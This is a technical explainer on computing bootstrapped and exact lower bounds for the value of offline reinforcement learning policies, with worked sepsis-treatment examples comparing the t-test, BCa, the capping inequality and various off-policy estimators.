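# Bootstrapped lower bounds on policy value, and what happens when many checkpoints are tested on one data split

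## What is a lower bound on a policy's value, and how does it decide deployment?

A lower bound on a policy's value is a number, computed from recorded data, that the policy's true average result should exceed with a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. Such bounds come from offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions only from existing records. A team needs one when it must decide whether to replace its current system with a new policy, or decision rule, that it cannot test in the real world. One popular way to get the bound is the bootstrap, which recomputes an estimate on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies.

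Sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's disordered response to an infection, is a much-studied case. According to *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), doctors treat it mainly with repeated doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and it is still hard to decide how much to give a particular patient. Hospitals hold thousands of records of what doctors gave and what happened next, and an algorithm can learn a dosing rule from them. Nobody may then test the rule on patients to see how well it works, so it has to be evaluated on the old records too.

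### The terms

A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses based on the patient's condition. A trajectory is the complete record of one episode's situations, actions and rewards, which here means one patient's stay in intensive care. The sepsis experiment in *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) divides each stay into four-hour windows with one decision per window. Its 5,000 training patients supply about 85,000 decisions, or about 17 per stay.

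The return G of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The policy value v(π) is the expected return when π chooses the actions. The simplest scheme for sepsis gives one reward, at the end, which is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. With γ = 1, the return is also 1 or 0, so v(π) is the survival rate that π would achieve across all the patients it treated. Because v(π) is an average, a policy with a higher value can still be worse for some patients.

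The behaviour policy π_b produced the data, and in this case it is the habits of the hospital's doctors. The target policy is the new one whose value the team wants to know, and off-policy evaluation means estimating that value from the behaviour policy's data. The team first divides its trajectories in two. It trains on the training split and keeps the other n trajectories, the test split, only for computing bounds, because a policy tends to look good on the data it was trained on. A checkpoint is a version of the policy saved during training. The baseline b is the value a new policy has to exceed, usually that of the system now in use.

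### Reweighting old records

How can records of what doctors did reveal what a different policy would have achieved? The classic answer is importance weighting: count a record more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it, and less heavily if it would have been less likely. The weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂)] × …

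Take an invented stay with only two decisions. Doctors give a high fluid dose first with probability 0.5, and the new policy does so with probability 0.8. Doctors then start a vasopressor with probability 0.2, the new policy with probability 0.6. A patient who got both has the weight (0.8/0.5) × (0.6/0.2) = 1.6 × 3 = 4.8. If the patient survived, the return is 1 and the weighted return is 4.8. If the patient died, it is 0. With made-up survival rates for each course of treatment, the whole example looks like this:

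| Fluids, vasopressor | Probability under doctors | Probability under new policy | Weight | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, yes | 0.10 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| High, no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Low, yes | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Low, no | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The doctors' survival rate is 0.69. Averaging the weighted returns over the doctors' own patients gives 0.10 × 4.8 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.80, which is the survival rate the new policy would achieve.

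That sum didn't use a model of the disease. The probability of a whole trajectory also depends on how the patient responds to each dose, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas's doctoral dissertation (2015), shows that those response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio. The method does require that doctors sometimes did whatever the new policy might do. If they had never started a vasopressor after a low fluid dose, that row would be missing from the data and the estimate would average about 0.70 instead of 0.80. As long as returns are never negative, such gaps always bias the estimate downward.

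### Why an estimate alone is not enough

The weighted returns average 0.80 in the long run, but a team has only a limited number of patients. More than half of the 0.80 comes from patients who got both high fluids and a vasopressor, and only one patient in ten did. In a test split of 20 patients, there is about a 12% chance that none of them got both treatments, and the estimate then averages 0.41, far below what the doctors already achieve. There is about a 13% chance that four or more did, and with exactly four the estimate averages 1.19, which is impossible for a survival rate. A team that sees only the estimate cannot tell which kind of split it has.

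The problem is worse in real stays because the ratios multiply. If the new policy were one and a half times as likely as the doctors to take each recorded action, 17 decisions would give one patient a weight of about 985. Newer learning methods have not solved this. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment with simulated patients, lists the high variance of such estimators among its limitations, especially for policies that depart from what clinicians do.

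Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. They were concerned with companies that use a policy to choose which advertisement each visitor sees, and that lose money if they switch to a bad one. They argued that an estimate of a new policy's value, without a confidence attached, doesn't justify that risk. They wanted a method that takes a confidence level and returns a number that the new policy's value should exceed with that confidence.

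### What the guarantee covers

Write L for the number that the method computes from the test split, and δ for the error rate that the team will accept, 0.05 for 95% confidence. L is a lower bound at level 1−δ if

Pr(L > v(π)) ≤ δ.

The probability is over repeated draws of the test data. Because the policy is fixed, its true value is a fixed but unknown number, and only L varies. If a thousand hospitals with identical patients and doctors each collected their own test split and computed a bound for the same new policy, on average no more than 50 of them would get a bound above the policy's true value.

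A 95% lower bound on a policy's value is often misread as a probability about that particular policy. Thomas's dissertation gives an example in which an executive asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance, and the researcher computes 0.8. The researcher can call 0.8 a 95% confidence lower bound, but can't say that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95, because nothing in that claim is random once the data are in. The 95% describes how often the procedure produces a bound no higher than the policy's true value. To put a probability on this particular policy, the team would also need to say how plausible good policies were before it looked at the data, and the bound doesn't include that information.

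### The deployment rule as a test

The team deploys the new policy if L > b and otherwise keeps the current system. This is a one-sided hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new policy is no better than the baseline, v(π) ≤ b, and the team rejects this hypothesis only when L, the lowest plausible value of the policy, is above b.

A false deployment occurs when the team deploys a policy whose true value does not exceed the baseline, so v(π) ≤ b. The team deploys only if L exceeds b, so in a false deployment L also exceeds v(π), which happens with probability at most δ. This limit applies to one test on one untouched split.

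The opposite mistake is to keep the old system when the new policy is better than the baseline but its lower bound is not. The guarantee doesn't limit how often this happens, which depends on how much better the policy is, how noisy the weighted returns are, and how many trajectories the test split holds. In the sepsis example, the new policy would raise survival from 0.69 to 0.80. Even with a gain that large, the team needs about 390 test patients for a 50% chance of passing and about 890 for an 80% chance, assuming the average of the weighted returns is roughly normal. If the team could treat patients with the new policy and count survivors, it would need only 36 for a 50% chance. The elevenfold difference comes from having to evaluate the policy on patients who were treated according to someone else's decisions. This is a mild case because each patient involves only two decisions.

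The advertising experiment by Thomas and his two co-authors follows the same pattern on a larger scale. They built a simulator from a large company's website data, in which the existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, some 12% more. It took 2 million trajectories for the 95% lower bound to exceed the existing policy's value, reaching 0.077, and even then they thought that so small a guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803. Radi (2022) points out in *A Framework for Safe Evaluation of Offline Learning* that a team that delays deploying a better policy also keeps paying for data it may no longer need.

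The argument for the error rate requires b to be known, but often it is only estimated. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) compares the bound with the average return in the logged data, which is an estimate of the current system's value. If the doctors' true survival rate is 0.69 but the recorded patients averaged 0.66, a policy worth 0.68 can correctly pass a test against 0.66 and still be worse than the doctors. The gap between the true and recorded averages will be small with plenty of records, but it may not be with a few hundred.

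A 5% limit on false deployments does not mean that 95% of deployed policies are improvements. Thomas describes an algorithm that ignores the data, answering "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and returning some policy the other 5%. If the baseline is set so high that no policy could reach it, every policy this algorithm returns is bad. The algorithm still satisfies the guarantee, because it returns a bad policy only 5% of the time.

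The error limit δ applies to only one test. Checking even two policies on the same data can raise the error rate to as much as 2δ, so Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use a fifth of their trajectories to choose a single candidate and save the rest for one test of it. Teams with many checkpoints will be tempted to test far more than two policies on the same data.

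### Safe and semi-safe methods

The same paper distinguishes two grades of guarantee. A method is safe if its error rate is at most δ without relying on any false assumption, apart from one about the environment that every method in this field makes. It is semi-safe if it would be safe except that it relies on a false but reasonable assumption. In his dissertation, Thomas also calls the underlying bounds exact and approximate, respectively.

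Why would anyone settle for semi-safe? Mostly because exact bounds can be useless. The textbook one, Hoeffding's inequality, takes the average of the weighted returns and subtracts

b_max × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where b_max is the largest weighted return that could possibly occur. In their first paper Thomas and colleagues tried it on Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. They had 100,000 trajectories, and the weighted returns averaged 0.191. But the largest conceivable one ran to more than a billion, although the largest they actually saw was about 316, and Hoeffding's inequality returned a lower bound of −5,831,000 on a quantity that cannot be less than 0. The bound is perfectly valid. Their own inequality, which caps extreme values before averaging, gave 0.154 from the same data, and that is a number one could act on.

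Even this improved exact bound needs a lot of data. When Thomas and colleagues used it to pick new policies for Mountain Car, it never led to a change with 50 trajectories, but it did with 900. The two semi-safe alternatives, Student's t-test and the bootstrap, needed fewer trajectories, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap assumes that resampling the test split reproduces how the estimate would vary across fresh splits, which Radi and colleagues acknowledge is not true of any finite sample. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) also acknowledge, in *Bootstrapping with Models*, that they give up strict guarantees to get bounds that are tight enough to use.

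Even safe methods assume that the future will resemble the past. Patients must keep arriving from the same population and responding to drugs in the same way. Thomas gives the example of bacteria that have become resistant to a treatment since the hospital collected its records, which would make the bound too optimistic about that treatment. Thomas and colleagues use this to argue for semi-safe methods, because a slightly wrong assumption of normality hardly matters compared with a badly wrong assumption about the world. The argument has some merit, but the two errors can add up, and being unsure whether future patients will resemble past ones is no obvious reason to be less careful with the statistics.

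The exact bounds assume that the behaviour policy's probabilities are known, as they are when a company's own software chose the advertisements. Hospital records don't include the probability that a given doctor would start a vasopressor, so the team has to estimate it from the same kind of records. Every weight then depends on that estimate, and a bound that would otherwise have been safe is semi-safe at best.

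## How does the bootstrap turn logged trajectories into a lower bound?

With a thousand test splits, a team could compute its estimate on each one and see how much it varies, but it has only one split. The bootstrap treats the n trajectories in that split as if they were the whole population and draws new splits from them. If the estimate changes a lot across these artificial splits, it would probably have changed a lot across real ones too.

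The simplest version is the percentile bootstrap, which Hanna and colleagues and Radi both use:

1. Draw n trajectories at random from the n in the test split, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some trajectories will appear several times in this resample and others not at all.
2. Estimate the policy's value from the resample.
3. Repeat both steps until there are B estimates.
4. Sort the estimates from lowest to highest.
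5. Use entry number ⌊δB⌋ in the sorted list as the lower bound L, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With δ = 0.05 and B = 2,000, L is the 100th lowest estimate.

Bootstrapping with importance weighting takes little compute because a trajectory's weighted return, X = w × G, depends only on that trajectory. The team computes each weighted return once, and each resample then only requires averaging n numbers.

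### An example with eight trajectories

Suppose a test split has eight trajectories with weighted returns of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 12. They average 5. One resample might be 3, 3, 5, 2, 6, 4, 3, 5, which averages 3.875. Another might include the 12 twice and average more than 6.

There are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 equally likely ways to draw eight trajectories from eight with replacement, few enough to count them all instead of sampling at random. Of these resamples, 3.9% average 3.375 or less and 6.0% average 3.5 or less. The cumulative share first reaches 5% at an average of 3.5, so the percentile bound is 3.5.

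The obvious alternative is Student's t-test, with its assumption of normality. Its lower bound is

L = X̄ − t × s/√n,

where X̄ is the average, s is the standard deviation of the returns, and t is the 1−δ point of Student's t distribution with n−1 degrees of freedom. Here s is 3.12 and t is 1.895, so L = 5 − 1.895 × 3.12/√8, or about 2.9.

The percentile bound is so much higher because it hardly depends on how large the return of 12 is. About 34% of the resamples omit the 12, and those average 4 instead of 5. They also account for nearly all the low averages. Only about one in 1,200 of the resamples that average 3.5 or less contains the 12. The bound therefore depends mainly on the other seven returns and on how often resamples omit the 12.

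If the 12 becomes 120, the percentile bound is still 3.5. The average rises to 18.5, but the standard deviation rises from 3 to 41, so the t-test's bound falls from 2.9 to about −9. One patient doing far better than expected therefore lowers the t-test's bound on the policy's value. The t-test assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetric, so a return 100 above the average implies that returns 100 below it are also possible. Importance-weighted returns often follow this pattern, with many small values and a few enormous ones.

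A higher bound is not necessarily better, because it may exceed the true value too often, and a single sample can't show how often that happens. Eight trajectories are also very few to represent every patient the hospital might have recorded. Hanna and colleagues describe a bootstrapped bound as approximating the error rate δ instead of keeping the rate below it.

The approximation improves as the test split grows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* for the simplest case, where the target policy produced the data and the estimate is the average return. With enough trajectories, the resampled averages vary around the original average just as the original average varies around the true value across datasets. Wang, Li and colleagues also warn that resampling whole trajectories can give highly variable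 results when there are few of them.

### Why resample whole trajectories?

The sepsis data from the previous section had about 17 decisions per patient. Plain importance weighting assigns one weight to each patient's entire stay, so the bootstrap has to resample patients rather than decisions. Some other estimators learn from single steps, and with those it can resample either.

Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, identified conditions under which the bootstrap gives correct confidence intervals for such estimators: there must be enough data, and the data must cover the situations and actions that matter. They acknowledged that these conditions often fail in practice. Later researchers objected that the method resamples single transitions (a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation) as if they were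 independent.

Decisions about the same patient aren't independent. A patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low at noon will probably still be in trouble at four o'clock, and doctors choose the next dose based on how the last one worked. Seventeen decisions about one patient therefore provide less information than one decision about each of 17 patients. In the extreme case where all 17 carried the same information, resampling individual decisions would make the estimate look about four times (√17) as precise as it is and put the lower bound far too close to the estimate.

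Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, tested the two approaches on Cliff Walking, a toy problem in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which learns to predict the total reward still to come after each action. Because they could simulate the problem repeatedly, they could compare each bootstrap's distribution of errors with the true one. Resampling whole episodes closely reproduced the true distribution, while resampling transitions gave one that was irregular and wrong. The behaviour and target policies were identical, so a mismatch between them can't explain the failure.

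That is one toy problem, but the explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to it, and later work also resamples whole episodes. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) does so while extending the theory to more flexible models. Wang and colleagues cite the same experiment as the reason to resample whole trajectories.

They also propose a method for teams whose records are incomplete. It uses every transition in the data to estimate how the environment responds to each action, then generates new trajectories from that model. Unlike the ordinary bootstrap, it can use a fragment of a patient's stay. However, the team has to trust the model, and their theory covers only problems with a finite number of situations and actions.

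### Why 2,000 resamples?

Thomas and colleagues set the number of resamples, B, to 2,000, following standard bootstrap textbooks. B has to be fairly large because the bound comes from the tail of the sorted list of estimates. With 200 resamples, only the ten lowest estimates determine the bound, so chance has a big effect on where it falls.

The example with eight returns shows the size of the error from drawing resamples at random. Counting every possible resample gives a lower bound of 3.5, but most real test splits are too large for a full count, so a team has to use random draws. With B = 200 resamples, only about half of runs give 3.5, while about a quarter come out lower and a quarter higher. With B = 2,000, about 97% of runs give 3.5. The 100th lowest of 2,000 estimates typically misses the true 5th percentile by half a percentage point, compared with one and a half points for the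 10th lowest of 200. With 20,000 resamples, the miss would be about 0.15 points.

Drawing more resamples reduces only the randomness introduced by resampling. A million resamples of eight trajectories contain no more information than the original eight. Extra resamples take almost no computing time when each one only requires an average, but some estimators have to be refitted on every resample. Hao and colleagues fit on smaller subsamples instead, which cuts the running time by a factor of about ten.

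### Adjusting the percentile for skew

The percentile bootstrap uses the 5th percentile of the resampled estimates as the lower bound. Thomas and colleagues use a refinement called the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa), which Bradley Efron introduced in 1987. BCa resamples in the same way, but it chooses which percentile to use based on two numbers calculated from the data.

The bias correction z₀ measures whether the original estimate sits in the middle of the resampled ones:

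z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of resampled estimates below the original estimate).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(−1.645) = 0.05, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If exactly half of the resampled estimates are below the original, z₀ is 0. If more than half are below it, resampling tends to lower the estimate. By the same logic, the original estimate is more likely than not to be below the true value. In this case z₀ is positive, which raises the bound to compensate.

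The acceleration a measures skew. To compute it, the team leaves out one trajectory at a time and averages the rest. If yᵢ is the average without trajectory i, and ȳ is the average of all the yᵢ, then

a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / (6 × [Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2)).

Cubing keeps the sign of each difference and gives large differences more weight. In the example, leaving out the 12 lowers the average from 5 to 4, while leaving out the 2 raises it only to 5.43. The 12 therefore dominates the sum, and a is about 0.089.

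Instead of the δ percentile, the team then uses the percentile

Φ(z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀))), where z = Φ⁻¹(1−δ).

For δ = 0.05, z is 1.645. If z₀ and a are both 0, the formula gives Φ(−1.645), or 5%, and BCa is the same as the percentile bootstrap. With a = 0.089 and z₀ = 0, it gives Φ(−1.645/1.147) = Φ(−1.434), or 7.6%. The 7.6th percentile of the resampled averages is 3.625, so the bound rises slightly from 3.5. The actual z₀ is slightly above 0, because 51.1% of the resampled averages are below 5, and this moves the percentile to 8.3. The bound is still 3.625 because the averages come in steps of one eighth. With larger splits the steps are much finer, and Thomas's version interpolates between neighbouring entries in the list.

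When returns have a long tail of high values, BCa can raise the lower bound without making too many errors. A lower bound is wrong only when it is above the true value, usually because the estimate is too high. With right-skewed returns, the estimate is too high when the test split includes more than its share of the rare large ones. Those returns also increase the spread, so the samples most likely to cause an error also have a larger gap between the estimate and the bound.

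Left-skewed returns have the opposite effect. They occur when a policy usually does well but occasionally ends in disaster. If the test split includes too few disasters, the estimate is too high and the returns look less variable than they are. The bound is then too close to an estimate that is itself too high, so BCa lowers it.

Reflecting the eight returns around their average gives −2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The average and the standard deviation haven't changed, but a is now −0.089, so BCa uses the 2.7th percentile. The table compares the 95% lower bounds for both samples, with z₀ set to 0 for simplicity.

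| Method | Right-skewed sample | Left-skewed sample |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 3.5 | 3.125 |
| BCa | 3.625 | 2.75 |
| Reversed percentile | 3.125 | 3.5 |

The last row uses the same resamples differently. Hao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use the gap between a resampled estimate and the original estimate to approximate the gap between the original estimate and the true value. For a one-sided bound, this means subtracting from the original estimate the distance between it and the 95th percentile of the resampled estimates. With large test splits, the distribution of estimates is nearly normal, and all these methods agree. With small, skewed splits, this reversed method shifts the bound in the wrong direction, giving the highest of the four bounds for the left-skewed sample, where a team has most reason to be careful.

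The way rewards are defined can affect whether weighted returns are skewed right or left. Large weights produce a long right tail when returns are positive and a long left tail when they are negative, as they are if the reward is −1 for every step until the goal. Thomas and colleagues rescale every return to between 0 and 1 before weighting it, which keeps the long tail on the right.

BCa can also adjust the percentile only so far. In any sample, a is at most 1/6, so with z₀ = 0 the team never uses a percentile above the 9.8th. Also, a measures only the skew in the test split, so it doesn't account for rare trajectories with huge weights if they are absent from the split. This is one of several ways a single bootstrapped bound can fail.

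### The truncated inequality

The exact bound that Thomas and colleagues compare with BCa and the t-test is their capping inequality from the previous section. It requires only that weighted returns are independent and never negative. It replaces every return above some threshold c with c itself, so that Yᵢ = min{Xᵢ, c}, and then computes

L = Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)) − s_Y √(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where Ȳ and s_Y are the average and standard deviation of the capped returns.

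Capping can only lower the average, so any lower bound on the average capped return is also a lower bound on the policy's value. The first subtraction allows for rare values that the sample may have missed. It grows with c, because c is now the largest value that could be missing, and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The second subtraction allows for ordinary variation and shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

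If c is too high, the penalty for rare values is large, and if it is too low, capping discards much of the policy's real value. The proof holds only if c is fixed before anyone looks at the returns used in the bound, so the team can't try every c on the test data and keep the best result. Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the returns to choose c and compute the bound from the rest. In his dissertation, Thomas sets aside a fifth.

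With only eight returns and δ = 0.05, the first term subtracted is already 1.23c, while the average of returns capped at c is at most c. The bound is therefore negative for any c, which is useless because we already know the value can't be negative. The formula can give a positive bound only with at least ten returns.

With plenty of data the first subtraction becomes negligible, but the second is still about 2.72 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for the t-test. The t-test subtracts less because its bound has to hold only for a normal distribution, rather than for every possible distribution.

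### How often each bound is wrong

Thomas and colleagues tested the three bounds in a simulation, using samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50. This is a right-skewed distribution of positive numbers, and its mean is 100. They computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 draws, repeated this 100,000 times, and counted how often each bound exceeded the true mean.

The bounds from the inequality were never wrong. Those from the t-test were wrong less than 5% of the time with small samples, and their error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed around 5% throughout.

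The inequality's record of no errors in 100,000 trials shows that its bounds are looser than they need to be. Putting the gamma distribution's true mean and spread into the formulas gives a rough idea of a typical bound. With 20 draws, the inequality gives about 16 even with the best possible c, while the t-test gives about 73. A team whose current system is worth 50 would almost never replace it based on the inequality, even though the new policy is worth twice as much. With 2,000 draws, the bounds are much closer, at about 94 and 97.

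In the dissertation, Thomas repeated the simulation with a million trials and samples as small as five. BCa's error rate was a little above 5%, though it stayed close to 5% for most sample sizes. This suggests that BCa delivers slightly less than the 95% confidence seen in the first simulation, as one would expect from an approximate method. The t-test doesn't guarantee an error rate of at most δ either. It was conservative here because the distribution was skewed to the right, and Thomas and colleagues point out that its error rate can exceed δ with other distributions.

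This simulation is only a partial guide for a hospital. It uses a gamma distribution because the heavy upper tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns, but those returns can be more skewed. One standard measure of skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 1.4 for this gamma distribution. In the invented sepsis example from the previous section, it is already 2.4 with only two decisions per patient.

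The weights are far more skewed for longer stays. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability at each of 17 decisions, and the new policy chooses one of them with probability 0.75. Each decision multiplies the weight by either 1.5 or 0.5. After 17 decisions, the skewness of the weights is about 47. In the dissertation, Thomas plots the weighted returns of 500,000 trajectories from a gridworld, a simple problem in which an agent moves between squares on a board. More than 70% of them fall in the first column of the histogram, and a long tail extends to the right.

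The simulation is good evidence that BCa works with moderate skew, even in fairly small samples, but it isn't evidence that its lower bound is wrong only 5% of the time with a few hundred intensive-care stays. A team that wants to rely on BCa for such data should run the same kind of simulation with returns as skewed as its own.

### How much data each bound needs

The Mountain Car experiment by Thomas and colleagues shows how the differences between the three bounds affect deployment. For each bound and batch size, they ran their procedure 100 times, each time choosing one candidate policy and testing it once. They recorded the average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the policy they ended up with, either the candidate or the initial one.

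With 200 trajectories, 160 of them used in the test, both the t-test and BCa reached an average of about 0.6. The inequality did worse, but using cross-validation to keep the new policy from moving too far from the initial one reduced the number of trajectories it needed from 900 to 400, without changing the bound itself. A search over a small training set tends to find policies that look excellent on that set and then fail the test, and keeping the candidate closer to the initial policy makes this less likely.

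Comparing bounds by average performance is slightly unfair, because a method that set its bounds too high would approve more policies and could look more efficient if most of them were good. In a longer experiment on the same problem, however, all three methods wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, so the advantage of BCa and the t-test doesn't seem to come from approving bad policies. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods led to an optimal policy.

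## Which estimate of policy value should be bootstrapped?

The bounds so far have used averages of importance-weighted returns, but the bootstrap can use any estimator that gives a policy value for each resample, and Hanna and colleagues write their procedure in that general form. When the estimator varies little from one test split to another, the resampled estimates are close together and the lower bound can be just under the true value. But if the estimator is wrong on average, the resampled estimates cluster around the wrong value, and the bootstrap doesn't reveal this error.

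### Two kinds of importance sampling

Ordinary importance sampling is the average from the previous sections:

IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ.

It is unbiased if the data have no gaps, but its variance is high.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weights average 1 in the long run, so the two formulas agree with enough data, but they can differ a lot in a small split. If four of the 20 sepsis patients from the first section, instead of the expected two, got both high fluids and a vasopressor, the ordinary estimate averages 1.19. The weights then average about 1.42 instead of 1, and dividing by that average brings the estimate down to about 0.84. If none of the 20 got both treatments, the ordinary estimate averages 0.41 and the weighted estimate about 0.71. The true value is 0.80, so the weighted estimate is much closer in both cases.

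However, the estimate has some bias. With a single patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's return. Its average is then the doctors' survival rate of 0.69, whatever the new policy is. As the split grows, the estimate moves from that rate towards the new policy's value, and the bias disappears.

Both formulas also have a per-decision version, which multiplies each reward only by the ratios of the decisions made up to that point. Later decisions can't affect an earlier reward, so their ratios only add noise. This version helps when rewards arrive throughout the episode, as in Mountain Car, but makes no difference in the sepsis example, where the only reward comes at the end.

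### Predicting outcomes instead of reweighting them

A team can avoid weights altogether by learning how patients respond to treatment. The model-based estimator fits a model that predicts what follows each action, simulates many patients with the new policy choosing the doses, and averages their returns. In the two-decision example the model consists of four survival rates, one for each course of treatment, and the estimate is

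0.48p̂₁ + 0.32p̂₂ + 0.12p̂₃ + 0.08p̂₄.

The multipliers are the new policy's probabilities for the four courses, and p̂₁ to p̂₄ are the recorded survival rates.

Hanna and colleagues identify two sources of bias. One is missing data. If no patient got low fluids and a vasopressor, the team has to assume something about p̂₃. The other is a model of the wrong form. Suppose the team's model assumes that survival depends on the vasopressor but not on fluids. Fitting it to the doctors' records would give survival rates of 0.85 with the drug and 0.65 without it. The new policy gives the drug to 60% of patients, so the estimate would be 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.77. More patients would make the estimate more stable, but it would settle at 0.77, not 0.80.

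Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) also learns from outcomes, but it works backwards from the last decision and doesn't simulate anyone. At each decision h it chooses the function Q̂ₕ(s,a) that best predicts, by least squares, the target

y = r + Σ π(a′|s′) Q̂ₕ₊₁(s′,a′),

where s′ is the next situation, the sum runs over the possible next actions a′, and Q̂ is zero after the last decision. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q̂₁ over starting situations and the new policy's first actions. In the example, FQE first learns the four survival rates. Averaging over the new policy's use of the vasopressor gives 0.82 after high fluids and 0.72 after low fluids. Averaging over its choice of fluids then gives 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.80.

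When the program stores a separate value for every situation and action, FQE and the learned model give identical answers. Otherwise FQE, like the learned model, can be wrong if the chosen class of functions has the wrong form. Hao and colleagues assume "policy completeness", which means that applying one backward step to any function in the class produces another function in the class. A class that merely contains the correct answer isn't enough, because an error in predicting late outcomes becomes part of the target for every earlier decision.

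### Correcting a model with weights

Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct its errors. The vasopressor-only model predicted 0.77. Its predictions are 0.05 too low for patients who got high fluids and 0.05 too high for those who got low fluids. The average correction, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, is 0.80 × 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.03. Adding this to 0.77 gives the correct value of 0.80.

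The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) applies this correction at every decision:

WDR = (average of v̂(s₁)) + Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ uᵢₜ [rₜ + γv̂(sₜ₊₁) − q̂(sₜ,aₜ)].

Here q̂ is the model's prediction of the return after an action, and v̂ is the average of q̂ over the new policy's actions. The weight uᵢₜ is trajectory i's importance weight up to decision t, divided by the sum of those weights over all trajectories. The term in square brackets is the model's error at one decision. When the model is good, these errors are small, so large weights have little effect on the estimate. The correction also ensures that the estimate converges to the true policy value as the data grow, even if the model is poor. Like weighted importance sampling, WDR is biased in small samples.

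### What each resample costs

The table compares the estimators on the sepsis example. Its last column gives the number of test patients needed for a 50% chance that the 95% lower bound exceeds the doctors' 0.69, assuming the estimates are roughly normal.

| Estimator | Needs the doctors' probabilities? | Recomputed on each resample | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | Yes | One average | 390 |
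| Weighted importance sampling | Yes | Two sums | 70 |
| WDR with the vasopressor-only model | Yes | The weighted corrections | 65 |
| Correct model, or FQE | No | The whole model or all the regressions | 64 |

Dividing by the sum of the weights is enough to cut the number of patients needed by more than four-fifths. A good model adds little further improvement here, but this is about the easiest problem possible, with only two decisions and no change in the patient's condition between them. Using the vasopressor-only model without the correction would take about 116 patients, because its estimates centre on 0.77, which is closer to the baseline.

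The estimators differ far more in how much computation they need. Importance sampling needs only the stored weights and returns. A model-based bootstrap with 2,000 resamples requires fitting 2,000 models and simulating patients in each one. FQE has to repeat its whole chain of regressions for each resample, which takes a lot of computation with neural networks. Kostrikov and Nachum trained each network for a million steps, and at that rate 2,000 resamples would take two billion steps.

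For WDR, Hanna and colleagues fit one model to the whole test split and reuse its predictions for every resample. The bootstrap therefore misses any variation in the model, though this should matter less than for a purely model-based estimate because the weighted errors correct the model's mistakes. Radi does the same but still uses only 224 resamples for WDR to save computing time, so the bound is the 11th lowest estimate.

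A similar problem arises when the behaviour policy is unknown. Radi and colleagues estimate it by training a model to imitate the actions in the test data, then use that one estimate in every bootstrap resample. The resulting bounds therefore don't account for error in the estimated action probabilities. Radi and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the behaviour policy biases importance sampling.

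### Tighter bounds from a model

Hanna and colleagues tested the model-based and WDR bootstraps on two tasks. One was Mountain Car, with a reward of −1 per step and at most 100 steps. The behaviour policy chose actions at random, and the target policy reached the goal in about 35 steps. Their model was a table of what had followed each action in each situation. Where the data contained no example, the model predicted the car would stay where it was.

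The other task was CliffWorld, where an agent has to steer past cliffs to reach a goal, with a large penalty for falling. Position and speed vary continuously, so a table can't represent the model. One model, fitted by linear regression, matched the true physics. Another had squared and cubed terms but no linear ones, so no amount of data could make it match.

For each dataset size, they drew 400 datasets from Mountain Car and 100 from CliffWorld, and computed 95% lower bounds with 2,000 resamples each. They compared these with bootstrapped importance sampling, using BCa. They excluded bounds above the true value from the averages, because a method that often set its bounds too high would otherwise look tighter than it was.

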